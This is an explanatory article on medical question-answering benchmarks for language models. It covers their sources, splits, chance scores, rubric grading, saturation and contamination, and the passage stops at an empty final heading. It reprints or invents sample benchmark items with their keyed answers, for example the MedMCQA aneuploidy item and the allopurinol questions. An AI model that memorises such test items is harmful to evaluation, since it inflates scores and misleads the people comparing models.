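# Medical question-answering benchmarks for language models: sources, answer formats, saturation and contamination

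## What is a medical question-answering benchmark, and how does it stop being useful?

A medical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of health questions that researchers use to compare language models. Every model gets the same questions and the same marking rules, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the models. AI companies report scores when they release a model, and medical researchers use them to track progress. The questions come from exams, research abstracts, patient records and health conversations. The marking method depends on whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own.

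*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reprints a sample question from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions. The question is which ultrasound finding has the strongest association with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes: (A) choroid plexus cyst, (B) nuchal translucency, (C) cystic hygroma or (D) single umbilical artery. All four findings are associated with a raised risk, so answering takes some knowledge, but anyone can mark the answer by checking whether it matches the recorded one, C.

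Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My father fainted an hour ago. He's awake but confused. Should I let him sleep it off?" To grade the reply, which can't be matched to a single correct letter, a physician writes a list of criteria and gives each one points. In this invented case, telling the user to get emergency help now might earn 10 points, warning against leaving the father alone might earn 5, and suggesting that he sleep first might lose 8. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the total of all the positive points. A reply that only urges emergency help gets 10 out of 15, or 67%. A reply that gives both pieces of good advice but also suggests that he sleep first gets 7 out of 15, or 47%. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses this kind of scoring, as *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and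 colleagues, 2026) describes.

### Items, splits and chance scores

An *item* is one question together with its recorded answer or its list of criteria. In a multiple-choice item, the *stem* is the text of the question without the options, and the *answer key* is the set of answers that the benchmark records as correct. Models don't always reply with just the letter of an option. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), whose *Medmarks* is a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, found that simple marking failed some correct answers because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. Their marking program accepts the letter, the text of the option or both, but fails a reply that pairs the wrong letter with the right text.

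A *rubric* is the list of criteria for grading a free-text answer. HealthBench rubrics have a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark. Physicians write the criteria, but a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually applies them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reproduces the judge's instructions. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion with its points, and returns true or false. In one worked example, the assistant fails to tell an unconscious user to go to hospital, and the correct verdict is false. If a criterion has negative points, the judge must still return true when the reply meets it, and the model loses points. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, note that judge models match human preferences well in aggregate but tend to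 favour long answers and their own output.

Many benchmarks are divided into parts called splits. Developers may train a model on the *training split* and try out settings on the *development split*, if there is one. The *test split* is for the final score, and no model should have learned from it. For example, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) describes Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was trained on the training splits of MedQA, MedMCQA and three sets of consumer questions. HealthBench and LongHealth, a set of questions on long patient records, have no training split, so a model trained on any of their questions has learned from the test.

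The *chance score* is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Other simple strategies can score higher. PubMedQA, which asks for yes, no or maybe, has a chance score of 33%, but a model that always picks the most common answer gets 55.2% (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019, *PubMedQA*). A score of 60% is therefore poor on PubMedQA but respectable on a benchmark with ten options. Free-text benchmarks have no chance score because there are no options to guess from.

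### The main benchmarks

The table lists the benchmarks in rough order of release. The figures for PubMedQA and the exam sets come from the papers that introduced them: the PubMedQA paper above, *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) for MedQA, *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), and *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025). The sizes of LongHealth and HealthBench come from the overview by Warner and colleagues, which gives no chance score for LongHealth. *InclusionMed* (2026) and *MDIA* (2026) both give 525 items for HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's follow-up for clinicians.

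| Benchmark | Released | Source material | Answer format | Test items | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | Abstracts of research articles | Yes, no or maybe | 500 | 33% (always "yes": 55%) |
| MedQA, US part | 2020 | US medical licensing exams, real and mock | One of four options | 1,273 | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams | One of four options | 6,150 | 25% |
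| MedXpertQA, text part | 2025 | US licensing and specialty board exams | One of ten options | 2,450 | 10% |
| LongHealth | 2025 (journal version) | Long synthetic patient records | Multiple choice | 400 | – |
| HealthBench | 2025 | Health conversations | Free text, rubric | 5,000 | None |
| HealthBench Professional | By May 2026 | Clinicians' conversations with a model | Free text, rubric | 525 | None |

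The published descriptions of two of these datasets are inconsistent. For MedMCQA, the statistics table of Pal and colleagues gives 6,150 test items and 4,183 development items, but a sentence in the same paper swaps the two sizes. Later work often uses the smaller set, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), a survey of leaderboards, calls it the test subset. Two MedMCQA scores may therefore come from different splits, which is worth checking before comparing them. For MedQA, the original exam questions often had five options, and Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each. Singhal and colleagues describe the set as having four or five options, and with five the chance score falls to 20%.

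A small test gives a noisier score than a large one. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 500 items will usually fall within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%. The margin is about 2.2 points on 1,273 items and about 1 point on 6,150. A one-point difference between two models' scores on PubMedQA may therefore be due to chance.

### From exam papers to graded conversations

The questions in the first sets in the table were originally written for other purposes, mostly to examine doctors. In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues at Google grouped several of these sets into MultiMedQA. It combines MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU (a general exam benchmark) with two existing sets of consumer questions, LiveQA and MedicationQA. The team added a seventh set, HealthSearchQA, made up of health questions that people commonly search for online. It has 3,375 questions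 according to the 2022 paper, but 3,173 according to a later review that cites the 2023 journal version.

MultiMedQA also exposed a weakness of exam scores. Google's model Flan-PaLM beat the previous best result on every multiple-choice set in the group, with 67.6% on MedQA. But a panel of clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its long answers to consumer questions agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by clinicians. After the team adapted the model with a few worked examples, the figure rose to 92.6%, so the gap was due partly to how the model answered and not only to missing medical knowledge. A multiple-choice test could not have shown the gap or the improvement. But panels of clinicians are slow and expensive. HealthBench kept the free-text answers and replaced the panel with rubrics that physicians write once and a judge model can apply to any number of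 replies.

There are many more medical benchmarks than the seven in the table. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), screened 3,917 records up to August 2025 and identified 39. They came from 22 countries, and 23 appeared after 2023. Eighteen include material in languages other than English. The smallest, on mental health, has 203 questions, and the largest exam collection has about 300,000. The review classifies 21 benchmarks as knowledge-based (testing recall and exam performance), 15 as practice-based (imitating clinical work such as taking a history or using a patient's record), and three, including PubMedQA, as hybrids.

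That split is useful but rough, since the practice-based group includes a Swedish licensing exam and a set of questions in the style of the US exam, both of which look much like MedQA. The review reports scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge-based tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based ones, and concludes that exam success does not carry over to clinical competence. That may well be right, but the review is comparing exam accuracy with the share of tasks an agent completes and the share of rubric points a reply earns, and 60% means something different on each scale. The reviewers declined to pool the results because the measures differ so much.

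### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark stops being useful when its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones, or when they do so for the wrong reason.

*Saturation* occurs when the best scores on a benchmark are so near the highest achievable score that the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models. That score, the *ceiling*, may be below 100%, because even a sound model will lose marks if some items are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. The distance from the best current score to the ceiling is the *headroom*. MedQA's headroom shrank quickly. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly, Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in 2024.

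Sayed and Schuldt instead call a benchmark saturated when it has become too easy and models reach baseline human performance. A benchmark can meet this standard long before it stops being useful for distinguishing between models. On PubMedQA, a single human annotator scored 78.0%, and Flan-PaLM scored 79.0% in 2022. PubMedQA was then saturated by the human standard, but it could still be used to rank models, because a score of 85% would have been distinguishable from a score of 79%.

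The best models can tie on a benchmark that is not saturated. Flathers and colleagues ran 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, and the five best scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to rank with confidence. The tie would indicate saturation only if the highest achievable score were just above that range. If a better model could score 0.9, the tie would mean that the five models are about equally good at handling these conversations, or that 610 conversations are too few to tell them apart.

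*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on an item may reproduce the recorded answer from memory without having the knowledge the item was meant to test. The risk is obvious for exam sets such as MedQA, whose questions were freely accessible online before they became a benchmark. Contamination by paraphrases, or by other questions with the same meaning, is usually called *soft contamination*.

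Saturation and contamination have different causes, and either can occur without the other. People often confuse them because both produce high scores that are hard to interpret.

A benchmark can saturate without any leakage. Medical experts checked 100 MedQA development questions from the US exams against 18 standard textbooks and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them. A student who reads those books and never sees the exam can do very well on it, and Jin and colleagues remark that the best students earn almost full marks. A model trained on the same books could too. Warner and colleagues attribute the near-saturation of MultiMedQA to the fact that most of it tests recall of basic medical knowledge, which the strongest models have largely mastered. This explanation doesn't rule out leakage, but it means that a score of 96% is not by itself evidence of leakage.

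A benchmark can also leak while its scores are still low. Suppose that a model would honestly answer a share *a* of the items, and that a share *f* of the items leaked into its training data. If the model recalls every leaked answer, and the leaked items are of average difficulty, its score becomes

*a* + *f*(1 − *a*).

If a model would score 68% without leakage, leaked answers to 10% of the questions raise its score to 71.2%. This wrongly ranks it above a model that scores 70% with no leakage, even though the higher score is still nearly 29 points below the maximum. The same leak adds only half a point to a model that would otherwise score 95%, because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Under these simple assumptions, leakage inflates scores most on hard benchmarks, which people turn to when the easy ones saturate.

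Saturation is easier to notice than contamination, because it shows up in the published scores once someone has estimated the ceiling. Contamination isn't visible in the scores, and outsiders can rarely search a company's training data for the test items. Fixing one fault usually doesn't fix the other. Harder questions give scores room to rise again but can leak as soon as they are public. Keeping questions secret prevents leaks, but they may still be too easy to separate the best models.

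## What do the benchmarks built from medical exams contain?

Exam questions for doctors mostly describe a patient and ask what to conclude or do, or else ask for a single fact. The US part of MedQA consists almost entirely of patient cases, and MedMCQA mostly of facts. Here is an invented question in the style of MedQA:

> A 52-year-old man comes to the clinic with two weeks of tiredness and a sore throat. He received a kidney transplant six years ago and has taken azathioprine and prednisone ever since. Five weeks ago another physician gave him a daily tablet to prevent attacks of severe pain and swelling in his big toe. His temperature is 38.1°C. Blood tests show low counts of red cells, white cells and platelets. His kidney function is unchanged. Which of the following best explains the blood counts?
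> (A) Iron deficiency (B) Rejection of the transplanted kidney (C) Reduced breakdown of azathioprine (D) Bone marrow damage from prednisone

And here is one in the style of MedMCQA:

> Allopurinol acts by inhibiting:
> (A) Xanthine oxidase (B) Adenosine deaminase (C) Thymidylate synthase (D) Dihydrofolate reductase

The answers are C and A, and both depend on knowing that allopurinol blocks xanthine oxidase. The short question requires only that fact. The long question never mentions gout or allopurinol, so the reader has to infer from the toe that the man has gout and that the new tablet is probably allopurinol. The reader also has to recall that xanthine oxidase helps to clear azathioprine from the body, and conclude that azathioprine has built up and is suppressing the bone marrow. Among the wrong options, rejection is unlikely because kidney function is unchanged, and iron deficiency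 would not lower the white cells.

### MedQA

MedQA, collected by Jin and colleagues, contains licensing exam questions from the United States (12,723 in English), mainland China (34,251 in simplified Chinese) and Taiwan (14,123 in traditional Chinese). Only the Taiwanese questions came directly from the examiners, whose official papers the team downloaded and converted to text. The mainland Chinese questions came from an online question bank, and the US ones came from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, which are study sites for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The dataset mixes real exam questions with mock ones, so a MedQA score is not a score on the real exam, even though people often describe the US part as USMLE questions.

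Recent papers generally use only the US part and call it MedQA. Jin and colleagues divided it at random into 10,178 training, 1,272 development and 1,273 test questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 28 model configurations on all 1,273 test questions, including 108 they flagged as possibly referring to a missing picture.

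Jin and colleagues cut the MedQA questions to four options to comply with fair use rules, but a five-option version is also in use. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran seven models on both versions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, and every model scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower with five options. GPT-4 fell from 78.6% to 74.2%. This drop is larger than the gap between many rival models, so two MedQA scores are comparable only if both come from versions with the same number of options.

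The USMLE has three stages, called Steps. Step 1 mainly tests textbook knowledge, while Steps 2 and 3 require candidates to apply it to patients. Chen and colleagues sorted the MedQA test set into 679 Step 1 questions and 594 from the later Steps. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4 scored 77.8% on Step 1 and 79.6% on the rest.

MedQA began as an open-book test. Jin and colleagues split their 18 English textbooks into 231,581 paragraphs and built systems that searched them before choosing an option. Most models now get only the question and its options, but some systems still retrieve evidence before answering. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), for example, does this with several cooperating models.

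In the early searches, patient cases were much harder to look up than facts. In samples of 100 development questions, 98% of the US questions were patient cases, compared with 25% of the mainland Chinese and 31% of the Taiwanese ones. Two doctors read the search's top 25 paragraphs for each sampled question and found no useful evidence for 68% of the US questions, compared with 4% of the mainland Chinese ones. The textbooks usually contained the answer to the US questions, but the search matched individual symptoms and missed what connected them. A search on the man with the sore throat would probably turn up pages on throat infections and anaemia. The system would have to work out which tablet he was taking before it could find the page on allopurinol and azathioprine.

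### MedMCQA

MedMCQA is much larger. Pal and colleagues gathered 193,155 questions, which papers usually round to 194,000, from two Indian exams that doctors take to enter specialist training and from mock tests for those exams. The two exams are AIIMS PG, run by the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, and NEET PG, run by the National Board of Examinations.

The questions are spread very unevenly across 21 subjects. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that dentistry is the largest subject in the test split, with 1,203 of the 6,150 questions, while "medicine" has 372. A model's score on that split therefore depends more on dentistry than on general medicine, which matters to anyone choosing a model for a hospital ward.

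The stems average about 13 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 117 in the US part of MedQA. Pal and colleagues call them "fairly long" and argue that they test more than ten kinds of reasoning. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a typical item as testing a single fact from one subject. Some questions require several steps, but stems this short leave little room to describe a patient. In a sample of answers that Pal and colleagues sorted by type, 22% were drug names and 11% were doses or other quantities.

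The team also removed many questions, including any that relied on an image or a table, had no best answer, or did not have exactly four options. They also dropped questions containing certain words, such as "graph", "map" and "India". Excluding "India" probably removed questions about Indian health programmes and local patterns of disease, which a doctor working in India would need to know about.

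Pal and colleagues divided the questions by exam, not at random, because exams tend to reuse questions and a random division would have put near-copies in more than one split. The training split consists of mock tests, the development split of NEET PG questions, and the test split of AIIMS PG questions going back to 1991. The researchers also removed development and test questions whose wording was more than 90% similar to another question in the dataset.

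The answers to the test split are not public, so researchers have to submit their model's answers to the benchmark's leaderboard to get a score. That helps to explain why so much later work uses the 4,183 development questions, whose answers anyone can download. Many papers call these the validation split. Zuo and colleagues compare models on all of them, and Nananukul and Kejriwal use a sample of 1,000 that an earlier study also used. Relying on the development questions loses much of the benefit of hiding the test answers, and a team may have tuned its prompts on the same questions it uses to report results.

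It is unclear whether development scores are higher or lower than test scores would be. Pal and colleagues infer from the larger vocabulary of the AIIMS questions, which make up the test split, that they are harder. But the test split has almost 50% more questions than the development split, so it would contain more distinct words anyway, and its question stems are shorter on average.

Models can score lower on short questions than on long ones. The best score that Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded was 94.7% on MedQA but only 83.8% on MedMCQA, which has shorter questions. A likely reason is that a case offers several clues, so a model that misses one can still find the answer from the others, while a short question may depend on one obscure fact. Errors in the answer key may also account for some of the gap.

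### The medical subjects of MMLU, and MedBullets

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Medical researchers usually choose six of these subjects: professional medicine (272 test questions), clinical knowledge (265), college medicine (173), college biology (144), anatomy (135) and medical genetics (100). Together they have 1,089 test questions, each with four options. Singhal and colleagues used these six in 2022, as did *SEMA-RAG* in 2026.

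The subjects cover quite different material. The professional medicine questions are practice questions for the USMLE, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, while one of the college medicine questions is about the main factors that determine success in sport. The subjects also differ in size, so the overall score depends on how it is averaged. A plain average of the six subject scores gives the 100 genetics questions the same total weight as the 272 professional medicine questions, whereas a pooled score counts every question equally.

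Chen and colleagues built MedBullets from 308 questions that the study site Medbullets had linked to on X (formerly Twitter) between April 2022 and December 2023. All are in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3, and each has a four-option version, a five-option version and an explanation written by medical professionals. MedQA also drew on the Medbullets site but contains none of these 308 questions.

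Models score lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version, about 12 points below its MedQA score. All 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 also scored lower on MedBullets, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. Most models in Chen and colleagues' test did better on MedQA's Step 2 and 3 questions than on MedBullets, so MedQA's Step 1 questions don't explain the gap. The newer questions in MedBullets may be harder, or models may have seen more of MedQA's older questions in training, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. MedBullets also has only 308 questions, too few to reliably rank models with similar scores.

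In the same paper, Chen and colleagues assembled 1,524 real cases from the Clinical Challenge series in the medical journal *JAMA*, whose editors choose difficult and unusual cases. GPT-4 scored 67.3% on these, about the same as on the simulated cases in MedBullets. Because the team could not redistribute the journal's text, they published links and a download program instead.

### MedXpertQA

By 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on MedQA, and Zuo and colleagues designed MedXpertQA to be an exam benchmark that was difficult for such models. Its questions come from the USMLE, the separate licensing exam for osteopathic physicians, and the exams of 17 American specialty boards, which certify doctors in fields such as family medicine. The benchmark also has a part with images, but the numbers below are for the text part.

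| Stage | Text questions left |
|---|---|
| Collection | 26,675 |
| Filtering by difficulty for people | 5,013 |
| Filtering by difficulty for models | 2,612 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 2,578 |
| Rewriting and physicians' review | 2,455 |

Five of the remaining questions serve as worked examples for models, which leaves 2,450 for the test.

**Difficulty for people.** For most questions the team knew what share of examinees had chosen each option. From these shares they calculated a Brier score,

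*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of options, *ŷᵢ* is the share of examinees who chose option *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A higher score means a harder question. Suppose that 40% of examinees choose the correct option out of four. If the rest divide evenly among the wrong options, *B* is 0.12. If 50% choose the same wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two, *B* rises to 0.15. The measure therefore favours questions with one very tempting wrong answer, although a question with an error in its answer key can produce the same pattern. The team set different cut-offs depending on how difficult medical experts had rated the question. About 17% of all the questions lacked this information and skipped the step.

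**Difficulty for models.** Three small open models answered each text question four times. If any of them was right all four times, the team dropped the question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as stronger models in the filtering, and the team kept questions that every model got wrong. The benchmark is therefore hard partly because of how its questions were chosen, and hardest for the models used to choose them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later scored 21.3% on the finished test, below the open model Llama 3.3 70B at 24.5%, possibly in part because the same version of Claude had helped choose the questions.

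To remove near-duplicates, the team compared every pair of questions by wording and by meaning. When two were unusually close in meaning, they kept the harder one. This removed only 34 text questions.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrased the questions without changing the clinical information. The team deleted wrong options that few examinees had chosen, kept the correct option and at least two wrong ones, and had the models write new wrong options until there were ten. A model may therefore have written up to seven of the ten. The human score that Zuo and colleagues report, 42.6%, comes from examinees who answered the original questions. Zuo and colleagues argue that the rewriting made little difference to human accuracy because the clinical content stayed the same, but those examinees never saw the new options, and at least some would probably have been misled by them.

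Licensed physicians then checked every question. By far the most common problem, found in 399 text questions, was options that did not apply to the question. The physicians corrected most of the faulty questions and deleted 123.

The rewriting was also meant to reduce leakage, since all the original questions were publicly available. To test this, the team gave GPT-4o the questions before and after rewriting and compared its explanations with the reference explanations. The overlap in wording fell from 0.189 to 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, rose from about 10²¹⁸ to 10²⁴⁷. The team concluded that the risk of leakage, already low, had fallen further.

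This is weak evidence. The perplexity figures are hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random among 200,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of only 200,000. The check covers a single model from 2024. A model that has learned the original question may also recognise a paraphrase of it, even if the new wording is unfamiliar. As further precautions, Zuo and colleagues did not name the exact sources of the questions and asked users not to post any of the questions online.

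### What exams leave out

An exam board has to mark thousands of candidates in the same way, so its questions supply the information a candidate needs, and each has one answer that the examiners can defend. The benchmarks keep this format. MedQA's instructions are to choose the one most appropriate option, and Pal and colleagues removed questions that had no best answer.

In a real clinic, the man with the low blood counts might not mention his new tablet if he saw no connection between a pill for his toe and a sore throat. The doctor would have to ask. An exam question can't test whether a model would ask, because the tablet is already in the stem. AgentClinic, a benchmark in Warner and colleagues' suite, does test this. One model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, in cases adapted from MedQA and other sources. The doctor has up to 20 turns to ask questions and order tests before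 giving a diagnosis.

Sometimes the missing information is not available, and the right response is to say so. MedQA gives a model no way to do this and doesn't penalize guessing. MetaMedQA, also in the suite, adds questions that are unanswerable, ambiguous or about fictional medicine, along with the options "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer". Zuo and colleagues suggest a related test for MedXpertQA, which would remove important details from a case and measure how much the model's answer changes. They add that a high score on their benchmark does not mean a model is ready for clinical use.

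Experienced doctors can also disagree about a case without any of them being wrong. SCT-Public, a set of 750 questions in the same suite, gives partial credit for this reason. Each question describes a patient, adds a new finding and asks how much the finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a test or treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2. An answer's score depends on how many clinicians on a panel chose it. If six of ten clinicians chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, a model earns 1 point for +1, half a point for +2 and about 0.17 for 0. An ordinary answer key would give no credit for +2.

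## How do benchmarks built on research abstracts and patient records differ?

MedQA questions are *closed-book*, meaning that a model must answer them from what it already knows. PubMedQA and LongHealth use *supplied-context* questions, which include the evidence in the prompt. PubMedQA supplies part of a study's abstract, and LongHealth supplies a patient's letters and reports. A high score on supplied-context questions is stronger evidence of careful reading and inference than of medical knowledge.

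### PubMedQA

Medical researchers often title their papers with questions. Jin and colleagues, who introduced PubMedQA in 2019, found about 760,000 such titles in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical articles. About 120,000 of these papers have an abstract with labelled parts, such as methods, results and conclusions. The conclusion normally answers the question in the title, so the team used the title as the question, removed the conclusion, and kept the rest of the abstract as evidence.

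One of the titles asks whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after the operation. According to the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins developed the condition, compared with 33% of the others. A model sees the question and the abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. These shortened abstracts average 239 words. In this example, the removed conclusion is that statins seem to help, and the recorded answer is "yes".

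The recorded answer in PubMedQA reflects what the study found, which may differ from what is true in general. Jin and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, most research questions deserve a "maybe", because a treatment rarely helps everyone. They chose "yes" if the paper's results pointed that way and "no" if there was no significant difference. They kept "maybe" for mixed results, such as a treatment that works only under some conditions. If a larger trial later found that statins did nothing for heart rhythm, the recorded answer would still be "yes". A cardiologist who relied on the later trial would be marked wrong, while a careful reader with no medical training could answer correctly.

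The dataset has three parts, and only the first has answers that people checked.

| Part | Questions | Where the questions come from | Where the answers come from | Yes / no / maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled | 1,000 | Titles that are questions | Two annotators | 55.2% / 33.8% / 11.0% |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | Titles that are questions | None | – |
| Artificial | 211,300 | Statements turned into questions | A rule that looks for negation in the title | 92.8% / 7.2% / 0% |

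The expert-labelled part contains the 500 test questions and another 500 for training and tuning. The two large parts provide extra training material. Few titles state a negative result, so most answers in the artificial part are "yes", and a model trained on it alone could learn to answer "yes" to nearly everything.

Jin and colleagues describe PubMedQA as a test of reasoning about numbers, and 96.5% of a sample of 200 questions involved them. But in 75.5% of the sample, the abstract also explains the numbers in words. For example, the statin abstract describes the rate of atrial fibrillation as "significantly lower" in the statin group, so a model can answer without understanding the statistics. Only 21% of the sampled abstracts gave numbers without explaining them in words.

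### Why "yes" beats one in three

Suppose that a model ignores the question and gives answer *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and that *pᵢ* is the share of questions whose recorded answer is *i*. Its expected score is

Σ *qᵢpᵢ*.

A model that guesses each of the three answers a third of the time scores 33% on average, however often each answer is correct. If it guesses each answer as often as that answer is correct, with "yes" 55.2% of the time, it scores 43.1% on average. Always guessing "yes" does best, scoring 55.2%, because "yes" is the most common correct answer.

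Jin and colleagues also reported macro-F1, which penalizes always answering "yes". Each of the three answers gets its own score, based on how often the model is right when it gives that answer and the share of questions with that answer that it gets right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three scores. Always answering "yes" scores 71% for "yes" and zero for the other two, an average of 23.7%. Later papers often report only accuracy, as Nananukul and Kejriwal do.

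### Where the human score of 78% comes from

Two annotators, both candidates for a medical degree, labelled the questions. One read the whole abstract, and the other read it without the conclusion, which is also withheld from models. If they agreed, either at first or after discussion, their answer became the label. Otherwise, they dropped the question. On the test set, the first answers of the annotator who read the conclusion matched the final labels 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other annotator.

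The usual human baseline is therefore the score of one person who helped to write the answer key. Whenever the two annotators agreed, both counted as right, even if they had made the same mistake. Dropping the questions they couldn't settle probably removed some of the hardest ones. Both practices push the score up. But several annotators working together usually do better than one, so Jin and colleagues call 78% a lower bound on human performance.

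The two scores also show how often the annotators initially disagreed. Every disagreement left at least one of them wrong, and their error rates were 22.0% and 9.6%, so they must have disagreed on between 22% and 32% of the test questions, which is a lot for a choice among three answers. Even the annotator who could read the abstract's conclusion gave a first answer that differed from the final label almost one time in ten.

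The best system in the 2019 paper scored 68.1%. The best current models score a few points above 78%, so they match the final labels more often than one trainee did. This result doesn't show that they read research better than experienced researchers do.

### LongHealth

Each PubMedQA item has one question about one short abstract. Lisa Adams and colleagues built LongHealth to test models on text closer to a hospital file. It has 400 multiple-choice questions about the records of 20 fictional patients. Each record is 5,090 to 6,754 words long, more than 20 times the length of the average PubMedQA abstract.

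Warner and colleagues divide the questions into information extraction, negation and sorting. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long texts for language models, reprints one negation question and one sorting question. The first asks which of five examinations a woman with lymphoma never had: bone marrow aspiration, a sample of spinal fluid, an MRI of the head, a lung function test or a cardiac stress test. The second asks in what order a man with multiple myeloma had his scans, and one option lists nine scans. With five options, random guessing would score about 20%.

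Finding one relevant passage usually won't answer a negation question, such as which of five examinations a patient did not have, because doctors rarely write down the examinations they didn't do. The model has to find the other four in the record, or read the whole record and notice which one is missing.

There are three tasks, which differ in the documents that the model receives. This invented question could serve for all of them:

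> Which antibiotic did Mrs. Keller receive for her pneumonia in March 2021?
> (A) Amoxicillin (B) Ceftriaxone (C) Doxycycline (D) Levofloxacin (E) Piperacillin-tazobactam

In the first task, the model has to find a fact in the patient's own documents. If one of Mrs. Keller's letters mentions a severe penicillin allergy and her discharge letter from March 2021 reports treatment with levofloxacin, the answer is D. The benchmark's scripts run the question five times with the documents shuffled, so that one lucky order doesn't inflate the score of a model that uses the start of a long prompt better than the middle.

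The second task adds the records of unrelated patients, and the model must find the answer among them all. One of these patients, Mr. Brandt, also had pneumonia in March 2021 and received piperacillin-tazobactam. The answer is still D, but a model that attributes his letter to the wrong patient may choose E.

**Recognising that the answer is absent.** The third task removes Mrs. Keller's documents and leaves only those of other patients. The question gets a sixth option, (F) "Cannot be answered", which is now correct. A model that chooses E has confused two patients. That mistake could be dangerous in a real hospital, because Mrs. Keller is allergic to penicillin and piperacillin is a penicillin. A model that chooses B may have relied on general knowledge, since ceftriaxone is a common hospital treatment for pneumonia. That knowledge would help in an exam, but here it leads to a made-up entry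 in a patient's history.

In the third task, as Warner and colleagues describe it, the patient's documents are always missing, so a model that always chooses "Cannot be answered" scores 100%. This weakness is much like PubMedQA's "yes" problem. The first two tasks wouldn't show that a model always chooses "Cannot be answered" if they don't offer that option.

*MedLoCoMo* (2026), a later benchmark with much longer patient histories, avoids this by asking two questions about each hospital stay that are answerable from the record and one that isn't. Answering and declining seem to be quite separate abilities. Qwen3.5-27B correctly declined 92.3% of the unanswerable questions and got 56.1% of the answerable ones right. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better on the answerable questions, with 58.4%, but declined only 38.8% of the unanswerable ones. Two of the 13 models never declined correctly.

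LongHealth also treats missing information in two ways. In a negation question, if the record never mentions a cardiac stress test, the model should conclude that the patient never had one. In the third task, the model should conclude nothing from missing documents. Both rules make sense for fictional patients whose whole history is in the file. Real patients also go to other hospitals, so a doctor who finds no stress test in the record often can't tell which rule applies.

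### Early results and the use of fictional patients

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) reported some early LongHealth results in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, which compares medical models with the general models they derive from. Adams was one of its senior authors. Models based on Llama 1 and Llama 2 couldn't be tested on LongHealth because the records were too long. Llama 2 models accept about 4,000 tokens, while each LongHealth patient's records average about 10,000.

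Llama 3 70B, a general model, did best on all three tasks. OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of it with extra medical training, scored lower, particularly on the third task. The extra training seems to have made it more likely to supply an answer that wasn't in the documents. But JSL-MedMNX-7B, a medical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than the original on the first two tasks and better on the third. It may have been better at noticing missing information, or it may just have declined to answer more often. By 2026, Warner and colleagues counted the first two tasks among the easiest in their suite.

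*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) excluded LongHealth because its data are synthetic, and instead used questions that experts had written about real records. The concern is reasonable, since real files contain copied paragraphs, contradictions and abbreviations that an invented case may lack. But fictional records don't expose any patient's private information, so anyone can download and check them. MedLoCoMo is a compromise in which a language model rewrites real hospital records, with identifying details removed, as conversations between doctor and patient.

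MedLoCoMo, which uses longer patient histories, also tests whether models can combine evidence from several hospital stays, which LongHealth's easier questions do not. GPT-5.1 answered 88.4% of MedLoCoMo's answerable questions correctly when the evidence came from a single stay, but only 39.9% when it came from several.

### What happens when the evidence is taken away

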